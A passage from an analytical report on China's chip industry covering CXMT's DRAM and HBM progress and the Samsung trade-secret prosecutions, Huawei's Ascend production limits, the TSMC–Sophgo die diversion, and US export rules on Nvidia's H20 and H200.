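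CXMT's best-known guide to this material was Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors and joined CXMT as a consultant. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, he had run Qimonda's early work on stacked capacitors, the design CXMT uses, and brought know-how that neither the patents nor the files contained. Patents are written broadly to cover rivals' variations and usually leave out the exact temperatures, gas flows and timings a factory needs. Internal files may record those settings, but only for Qimonda's machines and for processes several generations older than 19 nm. An engineer who had worked on those processes could say which results still applied and which experiments had failed. The patent licence gave CXMT legal cover, but the patents were of little use for making chips without such engineers.

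CXMT acknowledged in 2019 that it was also recruiting engineers from South Korea and Taiwan.

### The Samsung cases

Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing its 18 nm DRAM process, which it completed in 2016. The South Korean cases centre on the recipe for that process, a document that lists about 600 steps in order, with the machine and settings for each.

Prosecutors say that a Samsung engineer named Park copied process information by hand onto 12 sheets of notepaper in September 2016, before leaving for CXMT. They also describe a CXMT plan from August 2016 called "Project Hefei". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, CXMT allegedly meant to obtain the recipe by September, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and process 10,000 wafers a month by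 August 2018. According to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, prosecutors said in court that CXMT's own recipe grew from 536 to 615 steps after it hired a specialist in ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

The fullest account of the hiring is 채 (2026), *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their old salary after tax, and some of them joined in the name of a fertiliser company. Executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung. Investigators searching a server in another leak case found photographs of Samsung's recipe in a slide file, and this discovery led to many of the later arrests.

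| Person | Role at CXMT | Position by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | First head of development | Convicted; 6 years and 4 months in prison |
| Jeon | Planned spending on equipment | Convicted; 5 years in prison, with a further appeal possible |
| Nine others | Include the second head of development | Indicted in 2025; most say they did not know the recipe was stolen |
| Park | Process engineer | Wanted by Interpol and believed to be in China; not tried |

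An appeal reduced Kim's sentence from seven years to six. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial because the lower courts had treated separate trade-secret offences as one, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. At the retrial in April 2026, the Seoul High Court found that Kim had unlawfully acquired Samsung's trade secrets and given them to a Chinese company. Jeon was sentenced to seven years the same month. The High Court cut his sentence to five years in October because he had not worked directly on development and was helping as a witness in related cases.

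The photographs are better evidence than Jeon's testimony. He denied the charges throughout his first trial. On appeal he said he was "100%" sure that CXMT had used Samsung's recipe, because in 2018 it ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, and no company would do that without a recipe certain to work. But a state-backed company might take a risk that a private one wouldn't. Jeon also said he had worked only on processes down to 40 nm and knew nothing about the 18 nm process, and he had an obvious interest in co-operating.

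The other defendants argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling what they remembered. Jeon used to agree that this was possible but now says it isn't. CXMT declined to comment on the indictments when Reuters journalist Yang asked in December 2025. When CXMT signed the Rambus licence in 2020, Zhu said the deal showed how seriously the company took international intellectual property rules.

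Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won (about $3.6 billion) in sales in 2024 alone, according to Chen and Hsiao in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. This looks high because it slightly exceeds CXMT's total revenue for that year, which its share prospectus gives as about 24 billion yuan ($3.4 billion). Lower prices could account for some of the difference, but prosecutors also seem to have assumed that CXMT would have sold almost nothing without the leak.

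Even with the recipe, CXMT did not mass-produce 18 nm DRAM until 2023, seven years after Park allegedly copied his notes and five years later than planned. Its 19 nm chips of 2019 may have come from an early version of the same process, in which case the first chips were only about a year late. Prosecutors say that CXMT had to adjust and test the stolen data to suit its own equipment. Intel similarly struggled to move processes even between its own plants.

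### The HBM control and the limits on CXMT's plants

On 2 December 2024 BIS required export licences for HBM sent to China. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of stack area. An HBM3E stack of about 120 square millimetres reaches 10, and BIS said that every stack then in production was over the limit. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to Samsung and SK Hynix, whose South Korean plants use American machines. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the limits on AI chips instead. Chinese companies, especially Huawei, had stockpiled foreign HBM before the rule.

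BIS did not include CXMT among the 140 organisations it put on the Entity List that day, so the restrictions on CXMT's supplies depended on what each plant made. The 2022 rules counted a DRAM plant as advanced if it worked at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. In December 2024 BIS changed the test to a memory cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. CXMT's newest DDR5 chip fell just outside both limits, with a cell area of 0.0020 and a density of 0.239, according to measurements on the industry site SemiWiki. Six weeks later BIS tightened the limits to 0.0026 and 0.20, which cover that chip. It also extended the test to any DRAM die with more than 3,000 vertical connections.

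Suppliers therefore need an export licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to a plant making this chip. The rules restrict what suppliers may send but do not forbid CXMT to make the chip, so a prototype is not in itself a violation. Tom's Hardware's *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules* reports that SemiAnalysis accused CXMT of violating the rules by presenting an 18 nm DRAM at a conference.

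Equipment is still a problem for CXMT. The finest lines in its DDR5 chip have a half-pitch of about 15 nm, which takes more than two exposures on an immersion DUV machine. The extra exposures add to its need for imported machines, at least until Aishengna can supply Chinese ones.

### CXMT against its three rivals in 2026

CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue reached 10% for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까*. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are larger. In early 2025 TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* put CXMT three years behind them. In September 2026 박 reported industry estimates that the gap was about three years in both DRAM and HBM, depending on the product. These rough estimates suggest that CXMT has kept pace with its rivals but not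 gained much on them. CXMT has listed its shares in Shanghai, which gives it more money to expand.

CXMT began risk production of HBM3E in August 2026 and expected mass production by the end of the year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggested 2027 for mass production. In October, CXMT sent samples to two Chinese AI chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with roughly 70% at SK Hynix, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments*.

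According to HardverFokusz.hu, about 30% of the individual dies work and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for a combined yield of 21%. Manufacturers test dies before stacking them because one bad die can ruin the whole stack. If CXMT stacked its dies untested, fewer than one stack in 10,000 would contain eight good ones. Assembly losses also multiply, so if each of eight layers has a 96% success rate, about 72% of the stacks survive.

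The dies are the bigger problem, because even perfect assembly would raise the yield only to 30%. With a yield that low, CXMT could hardly sell ordinary DRAM on its present scale, so the cause is probably the extra holes or higher speeds that HBM requires. At the current overall yield of 21%, CXMT needs more than three times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each usable stack. It could use those wafers for ordinary memory, which is also scarce in China (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

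SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT would be a little under three years behind if it began doing so at the end of 2026. But CXMT's stacks reportedly perform more like HBM3, which SK Hynix has mass-produced since June 2022. By that measure, CXMT would be about four and a half years behind.

### Which channels mattered

Hired engineers probably contributed the most. They helped CXMT understand Qimonda's files, and its manufacturing recipe seems to have stabilised only after it recruited people from Samsung. But hiring is hard to separate from copying, because Park allegedly brought both his experience and his notes. That distinction decides whether the defendants go to prison, but it mattered much less for production. Imported machines were also essential, and they are the part of CXMT's supply that US controls can most easily restrict.

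Nobody outside CXMT can say how much of its current process derives from Samsung's. The charges mainly concern the 18 nm recipe, and CXMT has since developed a 16 nm process with cells 20% smaller. Prosecutors say the stolen technology provided the basis for CXMT's HBM. That is plausible because HBM is made of DRAM dies, but the recipe for an 18 nm die doesn't cover how to drill and stack them.

US limits on its own citizens do not stop a South Korean engineer from moving to Hefei, so closing this channel is mostly up to South Korea. In September 2026 South Korea widened its espionage law to cover spying for any foreign state. As 박 points out, the law protects state secrets but doesn't mention companies' core technologies, or foreign companies as recipients, so it might not apply to a case like Park's.

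CXMT was hiring Samsung's engineers in 2016, two years before BIS listed the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, so the export controls did not cause the hiring or the alleged copying. The controls had more to do with its move into HBM, which Chinese chip designers could buy from South Korea until December 2024. Cambricon and T-Head would have much less reason to test CXMT's HBM3E, which performs like HBM3, if they could still order HBM3E from SK Hynix.

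## Huawei's Ascend chips: foreign parts and domestic production

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei designs the chips itself, but through 2025 it relied on TSMC for many of the processor dies and on South Korean companies for the memory. SMIC now makes most of the new dies. The memory is harder to replace, because CXMT has only begun to make HBM. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and that their combined computing power will be less than 4% of that of the chips Nvidia produces that year.

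### What is inside an Ascend

| Part | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei | Huawei |
| Processor dies | Two of about 665 mm², many from TSMC | Two of about 400 mm², mostly from SMIC |
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix | 950PR: 128 GB of slower memory, probably from CXMT. 950DT: 96 or 144 GB of HBM, mostly Chinese |
| Packaging | Chinese plants | Chinese plants |
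| Software | Huawei's CANN | Huawei's CANN |

TechInsights identified the 910C's foreign parts by taking apart several of the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

The two versions of the 950 have the same processor dies but different memory. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt, which is mostly arithmetic, and then writes its answer, which takes fast memory. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage, where slower memory matters less. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. Huawei is putting the scarce HBM into the 950DT, which is due in the last quarter of 2026 and has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

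Packaging is a Chinese strength, since foreign chip companies have sent that work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. Software is a weakness, because Huawei's CANN, which dates from 2018, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since changed the hardware to make it easier to program, using some of the 950's die area to support the way CUDA programs run. In September 2026 Huawei said that CANN had more than 5,000 monthly active developers and that 61% of developers now came from outside the company (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*).

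### TSMC's dies and Sophgo

TSMC made the first Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019. In May 2020 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to chips Huawei designed, giving TSMC 120 days to deliver orders already in production. In August BIS extended the rule to any chip meant for Huawei, whoever designed it. TSMC can't run its plants without American machines, so it stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September.

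The 2020 rule worked only if the foundry knew where its chips would end up. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The die reportedly matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* TechSpot reported that unnamed sources had told Reuters that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it on to TSMC.

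Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed the orders, and BIS added it in January 2025. The company said it had never had any direct or indirect business with Huawei, according to Clarke, in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and later warned investors that it could not be sure where all its chips ended up, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*. TSMC may well have been deceived, but the die's size could have been a warning sign. At about 665 mm², it is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece, and few products other than AI chips need one that big.

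Estimates of how many dies TSMC made differ. Government officials told CSIS that it had made more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) gives a count of more than 2.9 million, and PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* reports nearly 3 million. The value of the orders doesn't show which estimate is right. Epoch AI puts the orders at roughly $500 million, which would buy 50,000 wafers at an assumed $10,000 each. At about 80 dies per wafer, that is 4 million dies before losses. Two million good dies would mean a yield of 50%, and 2.9 million would mean 73%. TSMC could plausibly have achieved either yield with such a large die.

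A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two, so the 1.3 million Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 needed roughly 2 million dies. Even by the lower number, TSMC could have supplied nearly all of them, although SMIC was making Ascend dies too.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $1 billion would be about the maximum if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

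### The foundry rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 BIS issued its foundry due-diligence rule, which reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any logic chip of the 16 or 14 nm generation or finer is an AI chip for data centres, which needs an export licence. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, lists three ways for a foundry or packaging company to overcome the presumption:

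- BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer;
- the foundry verifies the chip itself;
- a packaging company approved by BIS packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

Counting transistors is a rough way to identify AI chips. At the density of SMIC's best process, 113 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors would fill about 265 mm². The two processor dies of an Ascend 950 cover about 800 mm². If the rule had existed when Sophgo placed its orders, its chip would probably have had too many transistors, and TSMC would have needed an export licence.

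On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the second and third routes to designers if they or their ultimate parent companies are in China or another country of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Those designers now need BIS's approval. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS said it wanted "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced plants in third countries. 이 describes the target more bluntly as Chinese-owned front companies in south-east Asia that order chips kept just below the transistor limit.

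Honest companies will bear some of the burden. Small designers without BIS approval were the main users of the two routes. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean and may lose orders. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises foundries, packagers and designers to reassess how they check their customers.

The rules might also apply to chips other than Ascends. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through other companies. That would help Ascend production by freeing capacity at SMIC.

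### What SMIC makes for Huawei

In August 2023, three years after losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights found that SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, with a 7 nm process that relies on multiple patterning.

A phone processor is much easier to make than an Ascend because it is smaller. If faults land at random on a wafer, the share of dies with no fault falls exponentially as the dies get larger:

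yield = e^(−faults per cm² × die area in cm²)

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, which implies 0.26 faults per square centimetre. The same fault rate gives these results for a standard 300 mm wafer:

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
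| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

These numbers may explain why Huawei shrank the dies when it moved from TSMC to SMIC. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies gives about 20,000 mm² of working silicon, while a wafer of 910C dies gives less than half as much. However, the resulting chip is less powerful than one made from two full-size dies would have been. Real yields may be higher, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

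SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the first step on the wafer to the finished chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

Estimates of yearly output differ by more than a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 from the supply of dies and memory, and called the lower figure far too low. Kessler may have been counting only what China could make without TSMC's dies, which would explain much of the difference.

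Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate is nearly double that, at 1.5 million chips, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship that many.

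### From wafers to finished chips

The number of 950s that SMIC's wafers allow is:

wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, which they considered conservative. Suppose that Ascend gets a tenth of them, or 72,000 a year. With the 143 dies per wafer and 35% yield from the table, the sum is:

72,000 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 = about 1.8 million chips

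If packaging ruins one chip in five, as Epoch AI assumes, about 1.4 million are left. The tenth is a guess and the yield is an illustration, so the result could easily be half or double that:

| Die yield | 5% of SMIC's wafers | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 1.6 million |
| 35% | 0.7 million | 1.4 million | 2.9 million |
| 50% | 1.0 million | 2.1 million | 4.1 million |

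SMIC could therefore make the dies for a million Ascends with a small part of its capacity, even at a poor yield. It has other customers for the rest. The AI chip designer Cambricon needs wafers from the same lines to meet its target of 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is also building its own plants. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest buyer.

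### How memory lowers the limit

The scarcer of dies and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC can supply enough HBM in 2026 for only about 240,000 950DTs, assuming 96 GB per chip. At 144 GB per chip, the same memory would be enough for 160,000. SMIC's wafers would allow 1.4 million chips in the example above, so with Chinese HBM alone Huawei could use only about a sixth of the dies at 96 GB per chip.

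Epoch AI reaches its total of 1.5 million by adding other kinds of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM obtained by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips need foreign memory. Most of it comes from a stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the HBM control in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs, at eight stacks each and with a fifth lost in packaging. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000 chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures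 highly speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, because there would be only enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM is close to this. Their totals for Ascend production differ mainly because of the 950PR, which Huawei designed around slower memory and which accounts for half of its 2026 output. Patel and colleagues had thought such memory unsuitable for leading language models. The HBM control has therefore reduced the quality of Huawei's chips as well as their number.

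The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, the total computing power of the chips it produces would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China itself would supply to Huawei in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and raise that share to only about 11%.

### The newest chips and systems compared with Nvidia's

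Designers measure an AI chip's speed in petaflops, or million billion calculations a second. The figures below are for 4-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is often good enough for running a model. The figure for Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, is derived from Epoch AI's comparisons.

| Chip | Expected or shipping | 4-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
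| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia B300 | Shipping | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | about 35 | 22 |

The 950DT has less than a sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 but half its memory bandwidth. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. In 8-bit calculations, the 950DT has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

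Huawei announced in September 2026 that the 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*). The chip will have 288 GB of memory (ServerNews, 2026, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*). Its sister chip, the 960PR, will have twice the 4-bit speed that Huawei had promised (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead in computing power to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. If the 960DT arrives on time, the gap with Nvidia's Rubin would be about nine times.

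Having the design earlier does not increase the supply of memory, however. Each 960DT needs 288 GB, so the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would be enough for only 80,000 chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Multiplying the figures for one chip by the number in a system gives these peaks, where an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops:

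| System | Chips | 4-bit exaflops | Memory bandwidth (petabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 rack | 72 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT system | 1,024 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Ascend 960DT system | 4,096 | 16.4 | 39.3 |

The sizes of Huawei's systems come from *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Epoch AI lists larger systems, with 8,192 chips for the 950 and 15,488 for the 960. In Huawei's design, the 8,192-chip system consists of eight groups of 1,024, so the company may so far be selling single groups.

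A bigger system also wastes more of its computing power. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but in Huawei's largest systems, data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei says it has raised the computing performance of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35% of its peak, but it has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge its network.

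The biggest drawback of Huawei's approach is its energy use. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system of 384 910Cs drew about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, to do less than twice as much computing. Each calculation therefore took about 2.3 times as much energy. There is no comparable public figure for the 950. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, and Huawei is unlikely to have matched that improvement with another 7 nm-class process.

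### Stacking dies instead of shrinking transistors

SMIC's best process packs transistors about half as densely as the one TSMC uses for Rubin, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay about the same through 2030. In the long term, Huawei intends to increase density by bonding one processor die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to use this in phone chips from 2026 and in Ascends from 2030, and hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

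The method is risky for large chips because both dies have to work. At the fault rate used above, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Testing the dies before stacking them, as HBM makers do, would avoid some losses, but Huawei would still have to remove the heat from two layers of transistors under heavy load.

Unlike EUV lithography, stacking relies mostly on machines that Chinese firms can still buy. The main bonding machines are made by European and American companies, and BIS does not control them. The Dutch company Besi, which leads the market for one important type, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Some of the machines that drill and fill the vertical connections are already under export controls, and Huawei would need more of those machines to stack more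 than two layers.

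## Nvidia's H20 and H200: sales under export licence

Huawei can't make enough AI chips for China, and many Chinese companies would still rather buy Nvidia's. From 2022 Nvidia sold them chips designed to fall just below the US limits. In 2026 BIS also began approving exports of the H200, a much stronger chip. By November it had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China. Far fewer had reached the mainland, mostly because the Chinese government was delaying the rest.

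### How the limits shaped the chips

BIS rates an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Most AI chips do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the score is the same either way. Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit numbers give:

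- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The H200 therefore has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20.

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its computing-power score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the computing power the same and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service. The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for computing power. A slower connection hurts most in training, when thousands of chips keep exchanging results, but programmers can partly work around it. DeepSeek used H800s for one of its models.

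In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its die area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient dies into one powerful processor. These limits applied to data-centre chips:

| Total processing performance | Controlled if performance density is at least |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density |
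| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | Not controlled |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the gap in the third row. Its score is 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. It is a version of the H100 with fewer working cores on the same 814 mm² die. A smaller die would have been cheaper to make, but one below 740 mm² with the same computing power would have exceeded the density limit.

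The 2023 rule did not limit memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory than the H100 had. It could also restore the fast connection between chips.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Connection (gigabytes a second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 GB | 4.0 |
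| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 141 GB | 4.8 |

### What the H20 does well

A language model with 70 billion stored numbers of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip rereads all of them for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so the H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, can write at most 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H200 can write at most 69. At this task, the H20 is only 17% slower than the H200 and is faster than the H100.

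The time needed to read the prompt depends instead on how fast the chip does arithmetic. Each token needs about two operations per stored number, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs 1.4 quadrillion operations. At full speed, that takes 4.7 seconds on the H20 and 0.7 seconds on the H200.

The H20 also falls behind the H200 when it serves many people at once. A chip can read each of the model's weights from memory once and use it for every waiting user, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. For this model, that happens at about 37 simultaneous users on an H20 and about 206 on an H200. The H20 is therefore well suited to generating long answers for a moderate number of users, but poorly suited to training, which is mostly arithmetic.

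### Tencent's model

A company with enough H20s can still train a model on them. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), an early account of this, examined the code that the Chinese company Tencent published with its language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. The code used Nvidia's communication software, a number format that Nvidia's older chips don't support, and a direct link between chips that Nvidia offers only on data-centre products. These features rule out many chips but don't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so the identification depends on Tencent's own statement that it used H20s. Tencent had little reason to make a false statement about this, although it had openly used A100s for another model that year.

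Gupta and colleagues credit several techniques. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Tencent also trained it partly with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and split the model across many chips. The study concludes that controls that limit hardware are futile because better software overcomes them.

That conclusion goes too far, because American companies can use the same techniques on better chips. The study also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak computing power is only 15% of the H100's. Tencent reported that Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters per token and was trained on 7 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.2 trillion trillion operations. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, this would have taken 43 days on 10,000 H20s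 and just over 6 days on 10,000 H200s. A company with H20s has to wait longer or buy more chips, which takes more money and electricity, but Tencent was still able to train its model.

BIS now requires Nvidia to have an export licence to sell H20s to China, and it has begun to consider memory bandwidth as well as computing power. It has also made it possible for Chinese companies to buy H200s, so a study of what they can do with H20s is less useful for judging their current options.

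### The H20 stop and the payments

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. By July the company was saying that US officials had assured it of prompt approval, according to Wccftech. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies.

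In August BIS approved exports of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that these terms might be illegal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences. Former officials also objected in principle, because the United States had previously refused to bargain over national security decisions.

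China then discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The government raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 China's market regulator said Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust approval. Those terms require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors, which is hard to reconcile with US controls on the best ones.

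Beijing may have been bargaining for a better offer, as it was reportedly pressing Washington at the time to relax the controls on HBM. But Beijing kept restricting purchases after Washington offered the H200, which suggests that it also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The government would collect a 25% fee, and Trump said the sales would help keep US companies ahead, according to the South China Morning Post's *Lawmakers want US to disclose any approvals of Nvidia H200 China licences*. BIS changed its policy in January.

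Under the new rule, BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6 terabytes a second. Applications for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still face a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions. The exporter must show that the sale won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to US customers and that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including checks on its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. China may not receive more than half as many of the chips as US customers buy, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

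TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so without these arrangements Nvidia could have shipped it straight to China. Instead the chips went through the United States, where the government collected its 25% as an import tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. An import tariff is probably easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue.

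### Approvals, deliveries and revenue

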